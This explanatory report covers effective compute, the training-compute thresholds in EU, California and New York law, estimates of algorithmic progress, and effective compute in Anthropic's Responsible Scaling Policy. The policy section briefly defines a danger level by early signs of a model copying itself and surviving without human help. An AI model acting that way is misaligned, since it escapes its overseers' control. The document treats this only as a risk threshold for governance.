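# Effective compute and the updating of AI training-compute thresholds for algorithmic progress

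## Training-compute thresholds and what effective compute means

A training-compute threshold is the number of computing operations used in training above which a law or company policy places extra duties on an AI model or its developer. The European Union, California and New York have all set such thresholds in law. These thresholds stay fixed while training methods improve, so developers can reach a given level of ability with fewer operations each year. Effective compute is a single figure that combines the number of operations used to train a model with the quality of the training methods. Researchers use it to track progress in AI, and the AI developer Anthropic has used it in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

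### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that AI chips mostly use. This differs from a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, reaching 10^26 FLOP in a week would take roughly 530,000 of these chips. A real training run would need more, because its chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

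For many language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and D is the number of training tokens (the words and word fragments that the model processes). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. A parameter is typically used in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training program calculates how to correct the error.

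The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and get about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

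The same total can be calculated from hardware use by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. The Commission gives the example of an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. With a peak of 300 trillion operations a second per chip and 50% utilisation, the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

### Why more compute tends to give a more capable model

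During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. Its loss measures how badly it does so: the lower the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became, since no one can predict text perfectly. The second term is the error due to a finite number of parameters, and the third is the error due to finite data. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to the results of real training runs. Raising N or D lowers the loss but takes more compute, because C ≈ 6ND.

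If a developer splits each compute budget optimally between parameters and data, both error terms shrink in proportion to C raised to the power −αβ/(α+β). Loss then follows a single curve in C that falls steeply at first and flattens towards E. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law.

Models with lower loss tend to be better at practical tasks, but this link is looser than the one between compute and loss. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, cites arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3 models, where scores stayed near zero in the smaller versions and jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Either way, a FLOP threshold is an indirect measure of the dangerous abilities lawmakers care about, because compute predicts loss fairly well but loss predicts those abilities only roughly.

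### The thresholds in force in December 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first government threshold in October 2023, at 10^26 operations. Companies training models above it had to notify the US government of their training plans, describe how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters) and share the results of adversarial safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on entering office.

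The EU's AI Act sets the lowest threshold for advanced models, at 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider can challenge the presumption by supplying evidence that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

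The Commission also uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as a working test of whether a model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, counts as general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models must produce technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source releases.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The threshold dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass it within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming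 test*).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Any model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier model" by definition, and developers cannot rebut that classification. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two layers of duties. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using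 its models internally.

New York's RAISE Act has the same 10^26 threshold and revenue test, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's text, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's client alert. The Act will require developers to publish much the same information as California's law does, but will give them 72 hours instead of 15 days to file most incident reports.

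The laws count more than the first large training run. California and New York also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The Commission asks providers to count, as a rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. When a developer generates private synthetic data and keeps only the best samples, this includes the compute used to generate the discarded ones. Heim and Koessler had argued for counting only the main run, because scaling laws describe that run and fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. That figure is from 2024, and reinforcement learning has since become a larger share of training at leading developers.

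Two of the Commission's exclusions matter more here because the finished model gains ability from compute that its own FLOP count leaves out. Providers need not count compute spent on research that leads to more efficient training techniques, or the compute used to train a larger "parent" model whose outputs they use to train a smaller one (distillation). New York's original bill covered models distilled from frontier models, but the amendment removed that clause, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

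### Effective compute from a baseline curve

Effective compute is the training compute that a baseline method would need to match a model's performance. Dividing it by the model's physical compute gives the efficiency multiplier, which researchers also call compute-equivalent gain.

One way to measure a model's effective compute is to compare the model with a baseline method, meaning a fixed architecture, dataset and training procedure. Researchers use the baseline method to train models of several sizes, record each one's loss on a chosen test and fit a curve relating loss to training compute. They then give the new model the same test and use the curve to find how much compute the baseline would have needed to reach the same loss.

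Take an invented baseline curve:

L(C) = 1.5 + 0.5(C/10^24)^(−0.15)

A baseline model trained on 10^24 FLOP has a loss of 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0. A new model, also trained on 10^24 FLOP, reaches 1.9. Setting L(C) to 1.9 and solving for C gives:

0.5(C/10^24)^(−0.15) = 0.4

(C/10^24)^(−0.15) = 0.8

C/10^24 = 0.8^(−1/0.15) ≈ 4.4

The new model's effective compute is therefore about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and its efficiency multiplier is 4.4. The curve is so flat at this point that a gap of only 0.1 in loss corresponds to more than four times the compute. For the same reason, a small error in the loss changes the multiplier considerably. The multiplier would be 5.2 if the true loss were 1.89, and 3.8 if it were 1.91.

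The choice of baseline matters more than that. Measured against an older, weaker method, whose curve has 0.6 in place of 0.5, the same new model with a loss of 1.9 gets a multiplier of about 15. A figure for effective compute therefore means little without a stated baseline, and two companies with different baselines cannot compare their figures.

Effective compute also depends on the test used to measure it. As an invented example, suppose the developer of the new model put much more program code into its training data. On a test made of code, the baseline curve might be 1.0 + 0.5(C/10^24)^(−0.15) and the new model's loss 1.35, for a multiplier of about 11. On a test made of legal prose, the new model might do no better than the baseline, for a multiplier of 1. A model can improve by different amounts at different things, but effective compute is a single number. A regulator worried about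 cyberattacks and one worried about biological weapons might reasonably want different tests, and would then get different results for the same model.

Extrapolation is another problem. If the largest baseline model that anyone trained used 10^24 FLOP, the answer of 4.4 × 10^24 already lies beyond the data. Consider a second invented curve, 1.6 + 0.4(C/10^24)^(−0.1755). Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP it stays within 0.01 of the first, so it would be hard to distinguish the two using a handful of noisy training runs. For a new model with a loss of 1.9, the second curve gives a multiplier of 5.2 instead of 4.4, which is a tolerable difference. For a model with a loss of 1.7, the first curve gives about 450 and the second about 2,700. Thresholds exist to catch the strongest new models, which are also the furthest from any baseline model that someone has trained. Training larger baseline models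 would settle the matter, but it would mean spending huge sums on methods known to be outdated.

### Effective compute from a multiplier

The other construction runs in the opposite direction. It starts from physical FLOP and multiplies them by an efficiency multiplier that someone has estimated beforehand, usually from other models. Ho and colleagues do this with dates. In their model, algorithmic progress makes each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass:

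N_eff = N exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

Effective compute is about 6 × N_eff × D_eff, where N_eff and D_eff are the model's effective parameter count and effective training data. This is approximately the physical compute times exp((α′ + β′)(Y − Y₀)), where Y is the model's publication date, Y₀ is a reference date, and α′ and β′ are yearly rates of progress estimated from past models. For example, if the combined rate were a hypothetical threefold gain each year, a model trained on 10^25 FLOP two years after the reference date would have an effective compute of 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

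A multiplier based on dates is far easier to calculate and doesn't require testing the model, but it reflects average algorithmic progress across the field. Two models released on the same day with the same training FLOP get the same effective compute, even if one developer's methods are much better.

A developer can estimate its effective compute more accurately by multiplying the gains from its own improvements. If cleaner data makes training 1.5 times as efficient and a new architecture makes it 2 times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 times. This assumes that the gains are independent, but two improvements may partly fix the same weakness. It also assumes that a gain found in small experiments holds in a large run, but some gains vary with scale. For example, Ho and colleagues calculate that the better balance between parameters and data found by Hoffmann and colleagues cuts the compute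 needed by 2 to 4 times, depending on the size of the model.

### What a regulator can know before training ends

Developers have to reserve chips and plan a long run well ahead, so they can estimate its FLOP before it starts. The EU rules depend on such estimates. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training is complete. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error. California's definition also covers anyone who has begun a training run and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud company renting out the chips could confirm how much compute a customer used without learning the customer's technical secrets.

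None of these records contains effective compute. In the worked example, the baseline model and the new one each used 10^24 FLOP, and on the same chips their hardware logs could be identical. The models differed in their data and algorithms, and only testing the results revealed the difference. A developer can forecast the final loss from smaller runs, but a regulator would need the developer's methods, a baseline curve and an agreed test to check the forecast. A multiplier that depends only on the date requires none of these, but it gives the regulator no new information about the particular model, and using it amounts to lowering the FLOP threshold for everyone on a schedule.

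Heim and Koessler accept that effective compute is a better proxy for risk than raw training compute. They still prefer raw compute as a first filter, because a first filter has to work early and with little effort. They would leave finer judgments to later tests of what the model can do. The numbers above support them on the narrow point that raw compute can be measured more precisely. A 30% error in FLOP is small compared with the gap between multipliers of 4.4 and 15 for the same model.

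## How fast algorithms reduce the compute needed

A multiplier based on a model's release date needs a yearly rate of algorithmic progress. The usual starting point is a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, most of them at the research group Epoch AI. They found that the training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year. Later estimates range from about 1.6 to 60 times a year, largely because researchers measured different things.

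### The eight-month halving time

Ho and colleagues collected published results for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text. About 231 of the models came with everything the analysis required: a loss, a publication date, a parameter count N and a number of training tokens D. The researchers then put effective parameters and effective data into Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law:

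L = A/(N e^(α′(Y − Y₀)))^α + B/(D e^(β′(Y − Y₀)))^β

"Algorithmic progress in language models" tests around 90 variants of the formula and judges each by how well it predicts the performance of models left out of the fit. It usually leaves out the irreducible loss E, because the data gave a poor estimate of E and including it barely changed the result. The halving time in years is ln 2/(α′ + β′), so eight months corresponds to a combined rate of about 1.04 a year.

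Estimates of how long algorithms take to halve the compute needed are very uncertain, and the range widened between versions of the paper. The first version gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, based on the researchers' preferred variant. The abstract of the published NeurIPS version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. That range can't come from the preferred variant, whose interval in the published version is 3.3 to 11.3 months. It matches a pool of many variants, which has a median of 7.5 months and an interval of 1.7 to 22.5, although the body of the paper calls this a 95% interval. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, one of the paper's two lead authors, gives updated data as another reason for the wider interval. A halving time of 2 to 22 months means that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 64 and 1.5 each year, though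 the researchers doubt the fast end of that range.

The central estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms between 2014 and 2023, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over the possible orders in which the factors could be added. By this measure, larger models and datasets account for 60–95% of the performance gains, and algorithms for 5–40%.

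Anson Ho now says the formula's assumption that all developers have equally good methods is clearly false. Ho also reports an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

### Improvements that grow with scale

Individual inventions don't easily account for a 22,000-fold gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and swapped individual components for older ones. For each swap, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most swaps raised the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. The gains also overlapped. All the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, a type of network widely used for language before the transformer, whereas multiplying the separate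 gains predicts 21.7-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see whether the gains changed with scale. As compute grew, modern transformers and transformers with older components improved at nearly the same rate, while LSTMs improved more slowly. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They call the switch from LSTMs to transformers a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its efficiency multiplier grows with compute.

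Suppose that loss, measured above its floor, falls in proportion to C^(−a) for the old method and C^(−b) for the new one, with b larger than a. Setting the two losses equal shows that the new method's multiplier is proportional to C^(b/a − 1), which rises with C.

Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360 times:

- The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributes 352 times.
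- The better balance of parameters and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributes 3.7 times.
- Everything else they counted contributes about 2.6 times.

On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains become shares that add up, the first two make up 88% of the total.

A scale-dependent efficiency multiplier can grow without any new invention, simply because models get larger. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern transformers that differ only in size and whose training compute grows about 4.1-fold a year, the trend for notable models. The series' multiplier grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary transformers. The factor of 2 is the assumed gain from mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. This matters for thresholds because a regulator in 2026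 wants to know how much compute someone would need to match a transformer from 2023, and the growth measured against LSTMs doesn't reduce that amount.

Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) goes further and describes the eight-month figure as mostly an artefact of the method. Byrnes guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, have produced less than a tenfold gain in total, or about 30% a year.

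The experiments behind this view were very small. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 352-fold figure depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the two big improvements still accounted for most of the gain, but the exact multipliers are sensitive to the size of the gap. Anson Ho finds the explanation plausible but incomplete. He points out that models improved during the previous year without much growth in training compute, which gains from scale can't easily explain, and he thinks better data is the likelier cause.

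### Better data

Ho and colleagues' method could not separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) attributes most of the gain to data. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages, but now they filter heavily and add text generated by other models. Millidge does see signs that algorithms have recently begun to matter more, for example in reinforcement learning.

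In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest dataset gave a gain of 12.0 times over the oldest, and the newest recipe a gain of 3.7 times. Together they gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years, well below the product of the two separate gains.

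That is also well below 2.8 times a year. Patel and Han suggest that their models were too small to benefit from some improvements, and that different training data would have worked better on harder benchmarks. Their result for data may not apply to large models either, because a large model has the capacity to learn from mediocre text that would crowd out better text in a small one.

A practical case gives a similar figure. Nanochat, a small open project, matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 for the original. Byrnes roughly attributes this 600-fold fall in cost to cheaper hardware (6x), faster software (2.5x), better learning algorithms (5x) and better data (8x). Only the last two reduce the number of operations needed, together by a factor of 40 over seven years, or about 1.7 per year.

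### Estimates from benchmark scores

Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and deliberately left out post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main training run. To measure what users and regulators care about, researchers need a measure of ability that works over many years. Single benchmarks don't work for that long because new models soon reach the top score.

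Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this by placing models and benchmarks on a common scale. Each model m has a capability θ_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty d_b and a slope s_b. The expected score is:

score = σ(s_b(θ_m − d_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point. The researchers fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models and benchmarks that link them.

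Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version with rescaled numbers, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led it with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. In November Epoch switched the index to a Bayesian model, which gives better-founded uncertainty ranges (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*). The index uses one number to describe a model's ability. This works fairly well on average, but Claude models do better on a software benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and worse on one that uses images.

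To estimate algorithmic progress, Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

θ = k ln F + q

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and q is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, q rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

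The estimate depends heavily on k, which is based on only twelve models. The compute needed falls by a factor of 4 a year using the Llama 2 generation and by a factor of 20 using Llama 3.1, and the full range is 1 to 50. The researchers left out distilled models and assumed that gains are the same at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' results call into question.

### The 60-times estimate

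*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives a much higher figure. It estimates catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute that later developers need to match an existing capability. The estimate does not use scaling laws. It is based on scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of several benchmarks. For each of a series of score levels, the author listed the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model that had reached it, and fitted a line through their compute and release dates.

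The median fall across these lines is 16 times a year. The figure of 60 is a weighted average, with weights the author chose by personal judgment. The line for a score of 45 shows an implausible fall of about 30,000 times a year, and leaving it out lowers the weighted average from 57 to about 25. The author's overall estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Lines like these are unreliable because each depends on only a few models. Anson Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around five times less compute. Extrapolating that monthly rate over a year would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. The gap more likely arose because xAI had used compute less efficiently than OpenAI.

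Critics also objected to the benchmark scores. Developers may train newer models to do well on popular benchmarks, and test questions may leak into training data, so a newer model can match an older one's score without matching its ability. This inflates the estimate. Many recent models also "reason" at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use. Whether this inflates the estimate too depends on whether the extra running cost would stop anyone from using the capability.

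Distillation is harder to classify. DistilBERT, an early example that Anson Ho cites, kept 97% of a larger model's ability with about 3% of the larger model's training compute. Someone studying the quality of algorithms has reason to exclude such cases, because the larger model had to exist first. But they belong in a regulator's estimate, because once the larger model exists, other developers can often train their own models on its outputs.

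### Catch-up, the frontier and prices

Catch-up progress is easy to confuse with frontier progress, which is how much the best models improve each year through both better methods and more compute. Epoch AI reports that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. On the original scale, Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, of which about 0.3 would have happened with no increase in compute. Frontier progress helps predict when a new dangerous capability might first appear, but not how much compute it takes to reproduce an existing one.

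Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers contribute to that fall, but neither changes the number of operations in a training run. After adjusting for both, *The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes only about a 3-fold fall a year to more efficient algorithms. The price of running a model can also fall while training compute rises, because developers often train a small model on far more text than would be optimal for training alone. This uses extra FLOP but makes the model cheaper to run.

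A threshold meant to track a fixed capability should be updated using the catch-up rate, because it is meant to identify the smallest training run that could produce that capability. The rate should include gains from better data, distillation and post-training, since a developer can use all three. The estimates below differ in how fully they cover these gains.

| Estimate | Period | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Halving time |
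|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Text prediction, no post-training | 2.8× (1.5–64×) | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Known inventions, extrapolated from small models | 2.1× | 11 months |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Public recipes and data, small models | 1.6× | 18 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 2023–2025 | Benchmarks, no distilled models | 6× (1–50×) | 5 months |
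| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Benchmarks, distilled models included | 16–60× | 2–3 months |
| Anson Ho | Best guess, 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10× (2–50×) | 4 months |

The low figures come from small experiments that exclude post-training, and the high ones come from benchmark scores that developers can inflate. For a capability that models first reached in the past few years, the true rate is probably between them. Anson Ho guesses 10 times, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and this was still the newest estimate on Epoch's topic page in November 2026. He doubts the interval can be narrowed soon, partly because developers publish little about the compute they use for post-training.

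## Effective compute in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from the company's models. From 2023 until early 2026, Anthropic used effective compute in these rules to decide when to test a model for dangerous abilities. From October 2024 it also used the measure to define how fast AI progress would have to be for the speed itself to be dangerous. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, frameworks like this one served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

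### Testing after every fourfold increase

Version 1.0, which took effect in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed its best model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2, which meant early signs of dangerous abilities but no serious risk of catastrophe. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model reached a level whose required safeguards were not ready.

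To keep that promise, Anthropic had to notice when a model was close to becoming dangerous, but a model's abilities grow throughout training and thorough tests take time. Anthropic (2023) therefore committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. It also committed to testing every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It planned to track effective compute through measures such as the model's loss on a test set.

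Regular tests alone don't prevent overshoot, because a model could pass one just below the dangerous level and then grow almost fourfold in effective compute before the next. Anthropic therefore made the tests easier than the dangerous tasks themselves, so that they would give a warning while the dangerous level still required about six times as much effective compute as the model had.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of T and, with a sixfold buffer, the tests give a warning from T/6 onwards. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model just below T/6 and gets no warning. The next test comes at four times that amount, just under 0.67T. It gives a warning, and effective compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before the model becomes dangerous. With a threefold buffer, the second test could come at almost 1.33T, when the model would already be dangerous.

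The remaining factor of 1.5 was meant to let training continue during the tests. If effective compute grows in proportion to training time and the run would reach T on day 90, the model passes 0.67T on day 60, which leaves only 30 days to finish testing. Anthropic expected that higher safety levels might need more frequent tests, for example at every doubling, which would leave a factor of 3.

If a test gave a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate whether the model was really close to the next level or the test was too conservative. If the model had already passed the level, the company would lock down access to its weights and consider deleting them.

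The buffer was the weakest part of this scheme. A developer can estimate a fourfold increase from a baseline curve, but setting a sixfold buffer requires forecasting how much more effective compute a model would need to go from passing an easy test to performing a dangerous task. In the autonomy tests, Anthropic created the buffer by setting a low pass mark. A model had to succeed on half of the tasks, and one success in ten attempts was enough for each. There is no obvious way to convert such a pass mark into a multiple of effective compute.

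Anthropic ran into this problem within a year. In the October 2024 entry of its policy update log, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not give confident predictions, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. This defence holds only while progress stays smooth, and a rough estimate would have failed to predict the sudden gains in arithmetic that researchers saw in GPT-3.

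The same review found that Anthropic had completed its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some of the tests had also left out basic ways to draw out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Underestimating a model's ability delays the warning, which uses up part of the buffer.

### The 2024 revision

Version 2.0 kept the fourfold trigger but dropped the sixfold buffer. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a full assessment, meaning that it had either at least four times the effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, asked for it. Anthropic lengthened the interval from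 three months to six because the shorter one had led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

Anthropic also changed the definition of effective compute. It now planned to compare a pretrained model with the baseline on a weighted mix of datasets from relevant areas such as coding and science. This makes the measure more relevant to dangerous abilities, but the result depends on the weights. The invented model from earlier has a multiplier of 11 on code and 1 on legal prose. If the two are averaged on a logarithmic scale with equal weights, its overall multiplier is √11, or about 3.3, which is too low to trigger a full assessment. If code gets two-thirds of the weight, the multiplier is about 4.9, and Anthropic has to run a full assessment. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and said it might replace effective compute with a similar metric.

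Anthropic measured post-training improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. A better prompt, or a program that lets the model use tools, can make the model much more useful without changing the pretrained model's loss. An effective-compute figure calculated from that loss therefore doesn't capture this gain.

The calendar rule assumes that post-training improvements arrive at a steady pace. In version 2.0, Anthropic guessed that they were adding the equivalent of a threefold increase in effective compute each year. At that rate, six months of improvements would multiply effective compute by √3, or about 1.7. The two triggers worked separately, so a model just short of both could have advanced by a factor of 4 × 1.7, or almost 7, without needing a full assessment. Under the old three-month rule, the figure would have been about 5.3, which is within the sixfold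 buffer. The revision thus allowed larger advances between full assessments than the old buffer could have covered, and it also removed the buffer.

Instead, Anthropic promised to test models with the resources a realistic attacker would have, and to forecast informally how much the results would improve with further training. It argued that the science of evaluations was too immature to support a precise buffer. That was probably true, but it also makes the informal forecasts unreliable.

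The policy also used effective compute to limit training. If a model fell just short of a dangerous capability, the Responsible Scaling Officer could restrict further training to less than a fourfold increase in effective compute until stronger safeguards were in place. If a model needed ASL-3 security that Anthropic could not yet provide, the company would not train another model of equal or greater effective compute. Effective compute suits this kind of comparison well because a developer can track the loss throughout pretraining and stop when it reaches a set value.

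### A thousandfold increase in one year

Version 2.0 also introduced a capability threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would cross it by being able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or by causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic defined such acceleration as two years of average progress within a single year, measured by the effective compute of the world's most capable model. The average came from the period between early 2018 and early 2024, and had three parts:

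- The physical compute used to train frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year.
- Better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold a year, the rate implied by Epoch AI's eight-month halving time.
- Post-training was worth a further 3-fold a year, by Anthropic's informal estimate.

Together these give a yearly gain of 4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35. Two years of progress is therefore 35², or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

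Squaring the yearly figure also magnifies its errors. The threshold should be about 550 if post-training was worth a factor of 2 a year, and about 3,500 if it was worth a factor of 5. The algorithmic rate is even less certain. Its published 90% interval is 1.5 to 64 a year, which would put the threshold between about 360 and 650,000.

Later benchmark data provide a rough check on the figure of 35. On the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and each one-unit increase in ln(effective compute) raised capability by 0.168 units. This implies that effective compute grew by a factor of e^(0.55/0.168), or about 26, each year. The agreement may be partly luck, since the same calculation gives a factor of about 13 using only the Llama 2 models and about 260 using only Llama 3.1.

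The threshold was also harder to meet than the phrase "two years in one" suggests, because AI that automates research does not immediately build more data centres. If physical compute kept growing 4.2-fold a year, algorithms and post-training would have to supply the remaining factor of about 290, compared with 8.4 in a normal year, which is about 2.7 times their usual speed on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic would also have had trouble checking the threshold whenever another company had the most capable model, because it would not have known that company's methods or compute use.

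In March 2025, version 2.1 made acceleration a separate threshold, called AI R&D-5. A model that crossed it would need at least the ASL-4 security standard, which is meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still contained the fourfold trigger and the thousandfold figure.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the industry.

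The fourfold trigger now appears only in the policy's history of changes. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It also publishes an analysis whenever it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, but the policy does not define that phrase numerically. This gives the company more discretion than the fourfold rule, which committed it to a number in advance, although outsiders would have needed Anthropic's baseline curve to check whether a model had reached that number.

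Version 3.0 kept the idea of dangerous acceleration but left out the figures of 35 and 1,000. A model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers wondered whether this meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, released that April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of improvement in capabilities. Because research has diminishing returns, Anthropic expects that doubling this rate would require far more than doubling researchers' productivity.

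### Measuring acceleration with Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model that Anthropic assessed under the new policy. The company's older tests could no longer show that a model was safely below the threshold. On one of them, the model sped up a small language model's training 52-fold, while a 4-fold speedup was considered equivalent to four to eight hours of expert work.

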